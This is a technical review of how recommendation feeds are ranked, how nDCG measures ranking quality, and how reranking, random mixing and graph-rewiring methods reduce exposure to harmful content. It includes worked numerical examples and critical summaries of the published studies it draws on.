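# Ranking Quality and Harm Reduction in Recommendation Feeds: nDCG Limits, Diversity Interventions and Their Measured Costs

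## How are feeds ranked, and what does nDCG measure?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees on a platform and arranges them in an ordered list, called a feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop of platform staff and academics, reports that most large platforms order feeds mainly by predicted engagement. This is an estimate of how likely a user is to click, reply, watch or share. People mostly look at the first few items, so the order determines much of what they read. Some high-ranking items are abusive, misleading or extremist. A designer can rank them lower, but the items that move up are ones the system expected the user to want less. Much of the research on this trade-off reports the loss in ranking quality using normalised discounted cumulative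 gain (nDCG), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close a list is to the best ordering available.

### From candidates to a feed

A platform may hold hundreds of millions of items, far too many to score for each visit. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, describe the usual solution, in which a first stage uses little compute to pick candidates and a model that needs more compute then ranks them.

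X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of its "For You" feed from the user's screen back to the underlying data. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Models then predict how the user would respond to each post. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

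In the version that X (2026) described in May, a model built on its language model Grok estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results. The total is the post's relevance score, the system's estimate of how much the user will want the post, measured by how likely the user is to act on it.

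According to Bekavac and Mayer, the blogger S. Messing found a company document in 2023 that gave one reply the weight of 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then engaged with the reply. With those weights, a 1% chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a 20% chance of a like. Outsiders can seldom check the current values. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code relied on a model, list or setting that X had not released.

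After scoring, the system sorts the posts and applies rules. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author already in the list and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Many platforms use hundreds of such extra terms, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Platforms also change how they make their predictions. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that LinkedIn now uses language models to find relevant posts by people outside a user's network. Elon Musk said in October that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

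In this arithmetic, a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. A post that insults the other political side can draw both cheers and rebuttals, and both raise the scores of similar posts later. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in a newest-first timeline. The engagement ranking's tweets expressed more anger, overall by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers typically vary) and by 0.75 among political tweets. The ranking also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Negative weights on blocks and reports work against this, though presumably least for people who agree with a hostile post, since they have little reason to report it.

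### What a designer can change, and in which content

Researchers call any change to a list after scoring "reranking", which includes removing, demoting and replacing items. When an item is removed, everything below it moves up a place. A demoted item stays in the feed, but fewer users scroll far enough to see it. To replace an item, the designer must also choose what goes in its place, such as a neutral video on the same subject. X's published description includes removal (of spam and gore, for example) and demotion, through the negative weights.

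A diversity intervention makes the items in a list differ more in topic, source or viewpoint, without requiring a judgement that any single item is harmful. Ten posts may each be unobjectionable and still all come from one political camp. X's main model scores each candidate without reference to the others, so its scores cannot reflect this. Any variety has to come from a later step, and the one X describes applies only to authors, so a feed could satisfy it with ten different people making the same point.

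Studies also differ in the content they try to reduce. Extremist content promotes or excuses violence, or the subjugation of a group, for an ideological cause. Polarising content deepens hostility between political or social camps, and it may be lawful and even accurate. Toxic content uses abusive language, whatever the subject. Unreliable content makes false or misleading claims, or comes from a source with a record of making them. The categories overlap, but plenty of material falls into only one. For example, a recruitment video for a violent movement or a piece of bad medical advice can be polite, while an abusive argument about football is toxic but fits none of the other categories.

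To act on any of these categories, a system needs a harm score for each item, either a yes-or-no label or a number from 0 to 1. Some platforms pay people to rate items, some train a classifier on such ratings, and some use a fixed rule based on, for example, how much traffic a website receives. Cunningham and colleagues warn that harassment classifiers can miss what users experience as harassment, partly because that experience depends so much on who is writing to whom.

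The choice of label can reverse a finding. The newest-first timeline was better for Milli's Twitter users when judged by anger. But when Guess and colleagues moved Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook's normal ranking also used signals of quality, which may well explain the increase. Whatever the cause, a result about toxic posts is weak evidence about unreliable ones, and a result about either is even weaker evidence about extremism.

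### DCG and nDCG

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, devised the measure for search engines ("IR" is information retrieval, the study of search). They started from two observations. A highly relevant document is worth more than a marginally relevant one, and a document is worth less the further down it appears, because the user is less likely ever to look at it. So they added up the relevance of the documents in a list, after dividing each by a number that grows slowly with its position. The form that most researchers now use is:

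DCG = Σ rel_i / log2(i + 1)

Here rel_i is the relevance score of the item in position i, and the sum runs from the first position to the last. DCG stands for discounted cumulative gain. On its own the total means little, since it depends on the length of the list and the scale of the scores. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible list gives the normalised version:

nDCG = DCG of the list / DCG of the best possible list

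The best possible list simply has the highest-scoring items in descending order, and its nDCG is 1.

Take a feed of five posts with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Position | Relevance score | Weight, 1 / log2(i + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.631 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.431 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.193 |

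The contributions add up to a DCG of about 2.207. Now suppose the designer has a harmless post with a score of 0.4 and can use it in various ways.

| Change | New order of scores | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last post with the 0.4 post | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.168 | 0.982 |
| Demote the top post to last place | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.105 | 0.954 |
| Remove the top post; the others move up and the 0.4 post enters last | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.912 | 0.866 |
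| Replace the top post with the 0.4 post | 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.707 | 0.773 |

Replacing the last post with a harmless one lowers the list's DCG by under 2%, while replacing the first post with the same harmless one lowers it by nearly 23%. The first post was more relevant than the last, so replacing it loses 0.5 of relevance instead of 0.1. The first position also carries more weight, so a relevance loss of 0.1 lowers nDCG by about 0.045 there and 0.018 in fifth place. Replacements therefore lower nDCG most at the top of the list, which is also where a harmful post has the most exposure, meaning the attention it can expect given its position.

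nDCG also depends on which list counts as ideal. The figure of 0.866 for removal assumes that the harmful post still belongs in the ideal list. If a researcher removed it from that list too, nDCG would be 1, showing no loss from the removal, because the remaining posts are in perfect order.

Published nDCG figures can also differ because papers use different discount formulas. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's own formula divides by the logarithm of the position itself, so with base 2, the first two positions keep their full weight. With that formula, replacing the top post gives an nDCG of 0.812 instead of 0.773.

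To judge whether a loss is large, Järvelin and Kekäläinen cite a rule of thumb from 1970s search research that differences under 5% are marginal and those over 10% are essential. That rule concerned older measures of search quality and may not hold for a social feed.

The logarithm in DCG reflects an assumption about how often users view each position. Jeunen and colleagues show that DCG can estimate the engagement a ranking will earn if, among other conditions, the weight at each position equals the probability that a user views it. Under that condition, the standard formula implies that 63% of users view the second post, 39% the fifth and 15% the hundredth. Jeunen and colleagues doubt that real feeds follow this curve and prefer to estimate viewing rates from a platform's own records.

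Another of their conditions is that a user's response to one post does not depend on the others in the list. This condition is built into DCG, which adds up scores one post at a time. Five near-copies of a post contribute exactly as much as five different posts with the same scores, so DCG leaves out any value that variety has to the reader. When the relevance scores are the system's own predictions, the original order is already ideal, so even a diversity intervention that benefits readers can at best leave nDCG unchanged. In tests that use recorded clicks or ratings instead, the original list usually scores below 1, so a rearranged list may score higher.

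Search and feeds also differ in where their relevance scores come from, which seems to me the most important difference for interpreting nDCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used scores from people who judged documents on a four-point scale, but feeds usually use predicted engagement. In that case, an nDCG of 0.95 means that the list keeps 95% of the discounted engagement the system predicted. It doesn't directly measure whether users found the posts worth reading.

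### Three kinds of cost

Researchers who write that an intervention "costs little" may have any of three measurements in mind.

Researchers can measure the loss of nDCG offline. They take existing lists and scores, rearrange the lists by computer and recalculate nDCG, without showing the results to users. These tests are common in academic work because they need few resources, anyone with the data can repeat them, and few academics have access to a platform's users.

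Another is the loss of engagement or retention online, when real people use the changed feed. Engagement means actions on items, including time spent on them. Retention means whether people keep coming back, which companies often track through daily active users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a trial before launch typically runs for one or two weeks, while a comparison with a holdout, a group of users whom the company leaves on an older version of the system, runs for six to twelve months. The length of the test matters because a drop in clicks during the first two weeks may or may not lead to a loss of users by the end of the year.

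Surveys can ask users about a single post ("is this worth your time?") or about the whole experience, and the answers sometimes differ from what their engagement suggests. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Tweets from the engagement ranking scored slightly higher overall than those from the newest-first timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets scored lower, by 0.18. Platforms can survey only a small fraction of what people see, so several train models to predict the answers. One company put the typical correlation between such predictions and real answers at only about 0.2.

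Public statements often fail to separate these losses. In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The first claim is about behaviour and the second is about users' opinions, so each needs its own evidence. Neither can be converted into an nDCG score. A score of 0.95 does not mean that a list has lost 5% of its viewing time, and researchers disagree about how well nDCG predicts such outcomes.

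## How is a single list reranked to reduce harm, and what does it cost in nDCG?

Reranking a feed can change both its DCG and its harmful exposure, which is the sum of the items' harm scores, each multiplied by DCG's weight for the item's position. This definition assumes that the weights reflect how much attention each position gets, which Jeunen and colleagues warn may not be true in real feeds. The losses of ranking quality in this section were all measured offline, mostly in nDCG.

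### A floor or a penalty

The five posts from the previous section have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. In this example, the first is harmful, with a harm score of 1, and the others are harmless. The harmless post with a relevance score of 0.4 is again available as a replacement.

One method sets a relevance floor. Among all the lists that keep nDCG at or above the floor, the designer picks the one with the least harmful exposure:

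minimise Σ harm_i / log2(i + 1), subject to nDCG ≥ floor

The other method is a penalty. The designer subtracts a multiple of each post's harm score from its relevance score and sorts by what is left:

adjusted score = relevance − λ × harm

The weight λ (lambda) is the amount of relevance the designer would give up to avoid one unit of harm. As λ rises, the harmful post moves down the list and eventually drops out.

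| Penalty weight λ | Place of the harmful post | Harmful exposure | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | First | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Second | 0.631 | 0.983 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Third | 0.500 | 0.971 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Fourth | 0.431 | 0.962 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Fifth | 0.387 | 0.954 |
| Above 0.5 | Removed; the 0.4 post enters last | 0 | 0.866 |

In this example, the two methods give the same results. A floor of 0.95 and a λ of 0.45 both put the harmful post in last place, and a floor of 0.85 and a λ of 0.6 both remove it. The early steps lower nDCG only slightly. Moving the post from first to second place cuts its exposure by 0.369 and lowers nDCG by 0.017. Removing it from last place cuts exposure by about the same amount, 0.387, but lowers nDCG by 0.088, about five times as much.

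Moving the harmful post to the bottom of the list lowers nDCG to 0.954. That is more than a third of the largest loss that reordering these five posts could cause, since even reversing the whole list gives an nDCG of 0.871. Removing the harmful post lowers nDCG slightly more than reversing the list does.

The value of λ that matches a given nDCG floor differs between users' lists because it depends on the gaps between relevance scores. In *FairSort*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a binary search to find it quickly. They were working on fairness to the sellers and businesses whose items a platform recommends, so they added a fairness bonus to relevance where this example subtracts harm. They proved that a list's nDCG is 1 when the weight is zero and never rises as the weight increases. The search can therefore try a weight in the middle of the range, check whether nDCG is above the floor,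 discard the half of the range that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. With their widest range and finest precision, this takes at most 11 rounds per user. They tried floors of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

The floor is easier to explain than λ, because a λ of 0.45 means little to anyone who doesn't know how the platform scales its relevance scores. *Equity of Attention* (2018), another paper on fairness, presents limits on lost quality and on unfairness as alternatives, and uses the limit on lost quality because it is easier to interpret.

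### Lists that a penalty cannot find

With more than one harmful post, the two methods can come apart. Suppose a list has two harmful posts, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, and two harmless ones, scoring 0.7 and 0.5. All four stay in the list, so the designer can only reorder them. Three of the possible orders are:

| Order (H marks a harmful post) | Harmful exposure | nDCG | Penalty weight that produces it |
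|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 H, 0.7, 0.8 H, 0.5 | 1.500 | 0.993 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.9 H, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 H | 1.431 | 0.983 | None |
| 0.7, 0.9 H, 0.8 H, 0.5 | 1.131 | 0.956 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

No order has both less harmful exposure and a higher nDCG than the one in the middle row, so a designer who requires an nDCG of at least 0.98 would want it. But no penalty produces this order. Moving the 0.8 post below the 0.5 post takes a λ above 0.3, and the 0.9 post falls below the 0.7 post before λ gets that high. A designer who uses a penalty therefore has to settle for the top row, which has 5% more harmful exposure.

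A list is "Pareto-optimal" if no other list is better in one respect without being worse in the other. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) states that sorting by relevance plus a weighted credibility score yields every Pareto-optimal order when the value of a list is a sum over its items, but the four posts above are a counterexample. This gap is well known in optimisation theory. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls the solutions that some weighting can reach "supported" and warns that a weighted sum may miss the rest when the options are discrete, as orderings are. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) adds that the number of missed solutions may grow exponentially with problem size.

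Missing many lists may make little difference, because there may be a supported list close to each missed one. In the example, the difference was 5% of exposure. An exact search also takes a lot of computing. *Equity of Attention* uses a yes-or-no variable for each item-position pair, or 10,000 variables for 100 candidates, so its experiments reranked only 100 preselected candidates at a time. Sorting by an adjusted score takes very little computing, which probably explains why most of the systems below do it.

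### Mixing orders at random

In the five-post example, no single list makes good use of an nDCG floor of 0.90. Putting the harmful post last gives an nDCG of 0.954, well above the floor, while removing it gives 0.866, below the floor. The designer can do better by showing different orders on different visits. If the system removes the post on half of all visits and puts it last on the other half, average nDCG is 0.910 and average exposure is 0.193. To average exactly 0.90, the system would remove the post on about 62% of visits, and average exposure would be 0.148.

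Some mixtures are wasteful. Alternating between first and last place gives an average nDCG of 0.977 and an exposure of 0.693. Simply leaving the post in second place is better on both counts, at 0.983 and 0.631. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, showed how to find the best mixture with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities P_ij that item i appears in position j. With u_i for the relevance of item i and v_j for the weight of position j, the programme is:

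maximise Σ u_i P_ij v_j

subject to: for each item, the probabilities add up to 1 over all positions; for each position, they add up to 1 over all items; and Σ f_i P_ij g_j = h

The designer states the goal in the last line. Singh and Joachims chose f, g and h so that two groups, such as male and female job applicants, got equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to their relevance. Their method can be adapted to cap harm, though their paper does not do this. In the adapted version, f_i is the harm score of item i, g_j is the weight of position j, and h is the most harmful exposure the designer will accept, with "at most" replacing the equals sign. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the programme to lists with fewer positions than candidates, which a designer needs in order to have the option of removing items.

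The solution is a table of probabilities, which a system cannot display as a feed. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. The system computes those rankings and their weights, then draws one ranking at random for each visit. It needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N items, or 17 for a list of five.

In an example from Singh and Joachims with six job applicants whose relevance scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, requiring equal exposure for the two groups lowered DCG from 3.819 to 3.803, or 0.4%. They point out that the loss could be far larger if the second group's scores were close to zero, since the constraint would still put those applicants near the top. The loss from a harm cap likewise depends mainly on how much less relevant the best harmless posts are than the harmful ones.

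Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random draw of the ranking to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same results. That makes sense for a search engine. With a harm cap, however, it could mean that 38% of users always get the harmful post and the other 62% never do, even though average exposure stays within the cap.

### A floor for every user or a floor on the average

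A platform can also limit the average nDCG loss across users. *Equity of Attention* mentions this as an alternative but sets its floor for each ranking separately. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (2023), which changes the links between items, also requires every item's list of recommendations to stay above a floor.

Suppose one user has the harmful post in first place, as before, and a second user has a list with the same five relevance scores but the harmful post in last place. Replacing the second user's harmful post with the 0.4 post leaves that user's nDCG at 0.982. If each user's nDCG must be at least 0.90, the first user's harmful post can be moved to last place but not removed, so an exposure of 0.387 remains. If only the average must be at least 0.90, the designer can remove both posts, because the two lists then score 0.866 and 0.982, which average 0.924.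 This eliminates all the harmful exposure, but most of the nDCG loss falls on the first user.

Wu and colleagues chose a floor for every user because they had seen earlier methods leave some people with much worse lists than others. But an individual floor can also keep a harmful post at the top. If a user's harmful post scores 0.9 and their other four posts score only 0.2 each, moving the harmful post down one place would reduce nDCG to 0.80. The post therefore stays at the top under a floor of 0.95, and it would stay there with a λ of 0.45 too. The floor reduces harm least for people whose feeds contain little else that the system expects them to want, and they may well be the people the designer was most worried about.

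### RankAid: a penalty and a bonus

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, tested a penalty on film recommendations for people at risk of suicide. Their method, RankAid, adjusts each film's relevance score as follows:

RankAid score = max(0, relevance − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ)

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), ρ is the film's risk, and τ is its therapeutic value (its potential to comfort or calm). The weights α and β were both 0.2. When v is 0, the formula changes nothing.

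The films and ratings came from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset. The researchers instructed the language model Qwen 3.5 to act as a clinical psychologist. It used each film's title, genres and synopsis to score the film for risk and therapeutic value and give it a label. It labelled 18% of the films harmful, 34% neutral and 48% therapeutic. *Toy Story* counted as therapeutic and the serial-killer thriller *Copycat* as harmful. No user was actually in crisis. The researchers raised v from 0 to 1 by hand and looked at how the top ten films changed. The neutral share in the table is 100% minus the two reported shares.

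| Vulnerability v | Harmful films | Therapeutic films | Neutral films | nDCG | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 37.6% | 0.220 | |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.162 | 26% |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.150 | 32% |

The starting nDCG is 0.220 rather than 1 because Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues compared the lists with users' actual ratings, which their recommender predicted poorly. As they say, the relative loss is therefore the one to look at. They call it "slight" and "acceptable". A loss of 26% to 32% may be acceptable for someone in a suicidal crisis, but it is not slight, because it is five or six times what a floor of 0.95 of the original nDCG would allow.

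Much of this loss probably comes from replacing neutral films rather than harmful ones. Fewer than one film in ten was harmful to begin with. Between v = 0 and v = 0.56, the therapeutic share rose by 40.6 percentage points, with 9.2 points replacing harmful films and 31.4 replacing neutral ones. Beyond v = 0.56, no harmful films remained, but nDCG still fell by a further 0.012.

The bonus for therapeutic films is the likely cause, though not the only possible one. Neutral films have an average risk score of 0.39, against 0.21 for therapeutic films, so the penalty also pushes them down a little. Based on these averages, the penalty lowers a neutral film's score by about 0.036 relative to a therapeutic film's in a full crisis, and the bonus widens the gap by about 0.071. A run with β set to zero would show how much harm reduction alone lowers nDCG. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues plotted results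 for many combinations of α and β but did not give the values.

The drop to 0% also needs cautious interpretation, because Qwen's scores determined which films the method pushed down and Qwen's labels determined which films counted as harmful. The result shows that the formula works as intended if the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

### Removing against replacing

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, used users' own judgements from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where viewers can tap "Do not recommend" or "Report". They set a cap on harm rather than a floor on relevance, requiring the share of flagged videos in a list of 20 to stay below a target on average. Their system drops every video that scores below a threshold. They raise this threshold on a held-out sample of past data until the average flagged share,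 plus a small allowance for the size of the sample, meets the target. The cap then holds on average for new lists too, provided that users keep behaving as they did in the sample.

Dropping videos lowered nDCG sharply because it shortened the lists. When De Toni and colleagues filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged, nDCG fell less. They had to exclude videos the user had skipped the first time, because people flagged some of these when shown them again, and the cap failed. The nDCG figures for replacement are somewhat uncertain, since the researchers assumed that people would watch a repeat for as long as they had watched the original.

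A cap on average harm has the same weakness as a floor on average relevance. De Toni and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, and users who flagged at least one video in a thousand seem to have had a disproportionate influence on it. People who seldom flag anything lost more videos than their own target required. The method also reduces only what viewers themselves object to, and someone who enjoys extremist videos won't flag them.

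*SafeCRS* (2026) describes a conversational recommender that learns to respect users' sensitivities during training, with no reranking afterwards. On a set of film requests, unsafe suggestions in the top five fell from 1.77% to 0.11%, while recall, the share of suitable films that the system found, rose from 4.7% to 7.3%. The paper presents this as evidence that safety and relevance need not conflict. But the same training also made the model better at its basic task. In a parallel test on games, for example, it learned to stick to items in the catalogue. A reranker has no such room for improvement when the system's own relevance scores define the ideal list, because the original order already has the highest possible nDCG.

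### Reranking without relevance scores

In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) reranked items without considering relevance. Their method prompts a language model to pick the more harmful of two items, or "none". An item gets a point each time the model picks it, and the items with the fewest points go first. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, and comparing each pair in both orders takes 380 queries. The researchers tried the question alone, with a definition of harm, and with examples.

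They built lists of 20 at random from labelled YouTube videos, with 10% to 50% harmful items, and measured how far down the harmful ones ended up. Their main measure, exponentially weighted normalisation (EWN), gives each position half the weight of the one above and runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best. For comparison they sorted the same lists by the scores of two moderation tools, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. They also tested lists of toxic comments and of hate speech. With 30% harmful items, the EWN scores were:

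| Test | Original order | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | Language model, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.842 to 0.864 |
| YouTube, Mistral 7B | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.742 to 0.824 |
| YouTube, Llama 2 13B | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.631 to 0.742 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.704 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.939 to 0.982 |
| Hate speech, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.698 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

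Oak and colleagues conclude that their approach significantly outperforms the moderation tools. That holds for GPT-3.5 on YouTube videos, where harm includes clickbait and gambling promotion, which the tools weren't built to detect. The tools did better on toxic comments, perhaps because Perspective had seen the test data in training, as the researchers suggest. With Llama 2, two of the three prompts left the lists worse than their random starting order. All three models are old, and current ones would probably judge harm better.

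One set of figures in the paper must be mislabeled. Oak and colleagues report the share of harmless items among the first five, and for the original order they give 70.5% when a tenth of the items are harmful and 74.8% when half are. In a random order, those shares should be about 90% and 50%. The reported values instead fit the share of a list's harmful items that fall outside the first five, which should be about 75% regardless of how many items are harmful. The figures for the first ten are all close to 50%, as this reading predicts. The harm ratios seem to be right, because they match the reported position of the first harmful item.

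If this reading is correct, the method with examples raised the share of harmless items in the first five from about 88% to 96% in the least harmful lists, and from about 50% to 72% in the most harmful ones. The methods still rank in the same order.

The paper doesn't measure relevance, and its lists were in random order, so there was no relevance ranking to disrupt. On a real feed, the loss in nDCG would depend on how many of the top items are harmful. In the five-post example, sorting by harm alone gives an nDCG of 0.954 if only the first post is harmful and 0.898 if the first three are, provided the harmless posts keep their original order. The model can also disturb that order by mistake if it labels one of two harmless posts as the more harmful.

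Someone outside the platform, such as the maker of a browser extension, can see the order of posts but usually not their relevance scores. Bayiz and colleagues designed a method for this case. It rewards orders that put credible posts where people are likely to see them, subtracts a penalty for the total number of places that posts have moved, and picks the order with the best result. They tested it on posts from X ranked by number of likes, with credibility scores based on users' fact-checking notes and a language model. Because they knew the likes, they could compare their results with the best trade-offs available to someone who has the relevance scores. Without those scores, the method came within 4% of the best trade-offs for users who view about five posts per visit, and within 7% overall. These percentages are based on the expected credibility and expected like-based score of the posts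 a user sees, so they are not losses of nDCG.

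## How much can changing a few links reduce exposure to extremist content?

The methods in the previous section treat each list separately, but on a video site one list leads to another, because each recommended video has recommendations of its own. A harmful video is a bigger problem if its recommendations lead only to more harmful videos than if they lead back to ordinary ones. Several research groups have therefore looked for the few recommendations that would most reduce harmful viewing across a whole site if they were replaced, which is called rewiring. They ran their tests offline with simulated viewers, and those that measured the loss of ranking quality used nDCG.

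### Viewers who click at random

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) models a video site as a graph in which each point is a video and each arrow leads from a video to one of its recommendations. Every video has the same number of recommendations and is labeled either harmful or neutral. After each video, a simulated viewer picks one of its recommendations at random, and those higher in the list are at least as likely to be picked as those lower down.

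The random walk covers only viewing that follows from recommendations, but real viewers also find videos in other ways. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) cites browsing data in which most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through external links. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models people who decline recommendations and find harmful items elsewhere.

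A harmful video's segregation score is the expected number of steps before a viewer who starts there reaches a neutral video. Take two harmful videos, A and B. Each leads to the other with probability 0.9 and to neutral content with probability 0.1. A viewer at A always takes one step, and nine times in ten that step leads to B, so:

score of A = 1 + 0.9 × score of B

The same equation holds with A and B exchanged, which makes both scores 10.

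For thousands of videos, a computer solves all the equations together. It puts the click probabilities between harmful videos into a table, M, and calculates the "fundamental matrix":

F = (I − M)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of F is the average number of times a viewer who starts at one harmful video watches that video or another harmful one before reaching neutral content. In the example, a viewer who starts at A watches A 5.26 times on average, counting the first time, and B 4.74 times. The segregation score is the sum of these, 10.

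Suppose that a single link accounts for 0.5 of A's 0.9 probability of leading to B. The other 0.4 would have to come from a second link to B, which a real list wouldn't have, but this keeps the example to two videos. If the designer points the 0.5 link at a neutral video instead, A's score falls from 10 to about 2.19. B's score also falls, to about 2.97, even though its own list hasn't changed, because most viewers who leave B go to A.

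The fall is so large because the starting probability of 0.9 is so high. Some harmful content on YouTube is much less closely linked. *MythTriage* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about opioid addiction and found that 12.7% of recommendations on videos supporting a myth led directly to another such video. Five steps in, the figure was 22.2%. Even if 22.2% applied to every myth video, the segregation score would be only about 1.3, so rewiring could reduce it only slightly.

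### Choosing which links to change

In this model, a rewiring replaces a harmful video in another harmful video's list with a neutral one, and the new link keeps the old link's click probability. Fabbri and colleagues looked for the k rewirings that would most reduce the highest segregation score in the graph while keeping the nDCG of every video's list above a floor. This floor is like the one in the previous section, but it applies to each video's list rather than each user's.

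Their DCG formula divides each relevance score by 1 + log2(i + 1) instead of the standard log2(i + 1). The weights therefore fall more slowly, and fifth place has 56% of the weight of first place instead of 39%. In the earlier list of five posts, replacing the top post with the 0.4 post gives an nDCG of 0.810 with this formula and 0.773 with the standard one, so a floor of 0.8 would allow the replacement only with their formula.

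Fabbri and colleagues proved that finding the best k rewirings is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. A fast method for rewiring would also quickly solve the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. They also proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best possible improvement, even 1%, is just as hard. One reason is that improvement depends on the highest score. If ten videos tie for the highest score and a set of rewirings lowers the scores of only nine, the highest score stays the same.

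The best single rewiring is much easier to find. Their greedy algorithm finds it, makes the change, updates the scores and repeats, up to k times. A graph of 31,524 videos with five links each has up to 5 billion possible rewirings, but the algorithm needs to consider at most 157,620, one per link. Because the walk ends at the first neutral video, all neutral replacements for a given link lower the segregation score equally, so the algorithm can take the most relevant one.

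The algorithm can also calculate the effect of each candidate without solving all the equations again. If it redirects a link from u to v that has click probability p, the score of a harmful video h falls by:

F_hu × z_v / (1/p + F_vu)

F_hu is the expected number of visits to u by a viewer who starts at h, and z_v is the segregation score of v. In the example, video A's score falls by 5.26 × 10 / (2 + 4.74), or 7.81, from 10 to 2.19. Some links matter far more than others. If walks from many harmful videos pass through u, F_hu is large for all of them, and one change to u's list lowers all their scores.

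The next rewiring in the example would be on B's list. Redirecting a link of probability 0.5 from B lowers both scores to 1.67, while redirecting A's remaining link would leave B at 1.9. But always choosing the best next rewiring can miss a better combination, and the hardness result means that nobody can say in general how much better that combination might be.

### Fifty changes among hundreds of thousands of links

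Fabbri and colleagues tested the algorithm on YouTube recommendations that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected for an audit of radicalisation, and on NELA-GT, a collection of 713,000 news articles labelled reliable or unreliable. They counted a YouTube channel as harmful if it belonged to the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), the "alt-lite" (which shares some of the alt-right's views but rejects open white nationalism) or the "intellectual dark web" (a loose group of commentators opposed to what they see as political correctness).

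| Graph | Items | Links per item | Harmful or unreliable | Highest segregation score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 100,000 or more views | 31,524 | 5, 10 or 20 | 48% | 589, 719 or 328 |
| YouTube, 10,000 or more views | 105,143 | 5, 10 or 20 | 43% | 598, 718 or 331 |
| News, August | 27,286 | 10 | 61% | 89 |
| News, September | 22,296 | 10 | 62% | 30 |
| News, October | 28,861 | 10 | 61% | 335 |
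| News, November | 26,114 | 10 | 65% | 75 |

With an nDCG floor of 0.9 and five links per video, ten rewirings cut the highest YouTube score by over 40%. Ten links are about 0.006% of the links in the smaller graph. The score stopped falling after 30 rewirings, when the floor ruled out any further useful change. With ten links per video, the score fell by nearly 80% within 50 rewirings. On the news graphs, 20 rewirings cut the highest score by at least 60%, and in October, four cut it by more than 80%.

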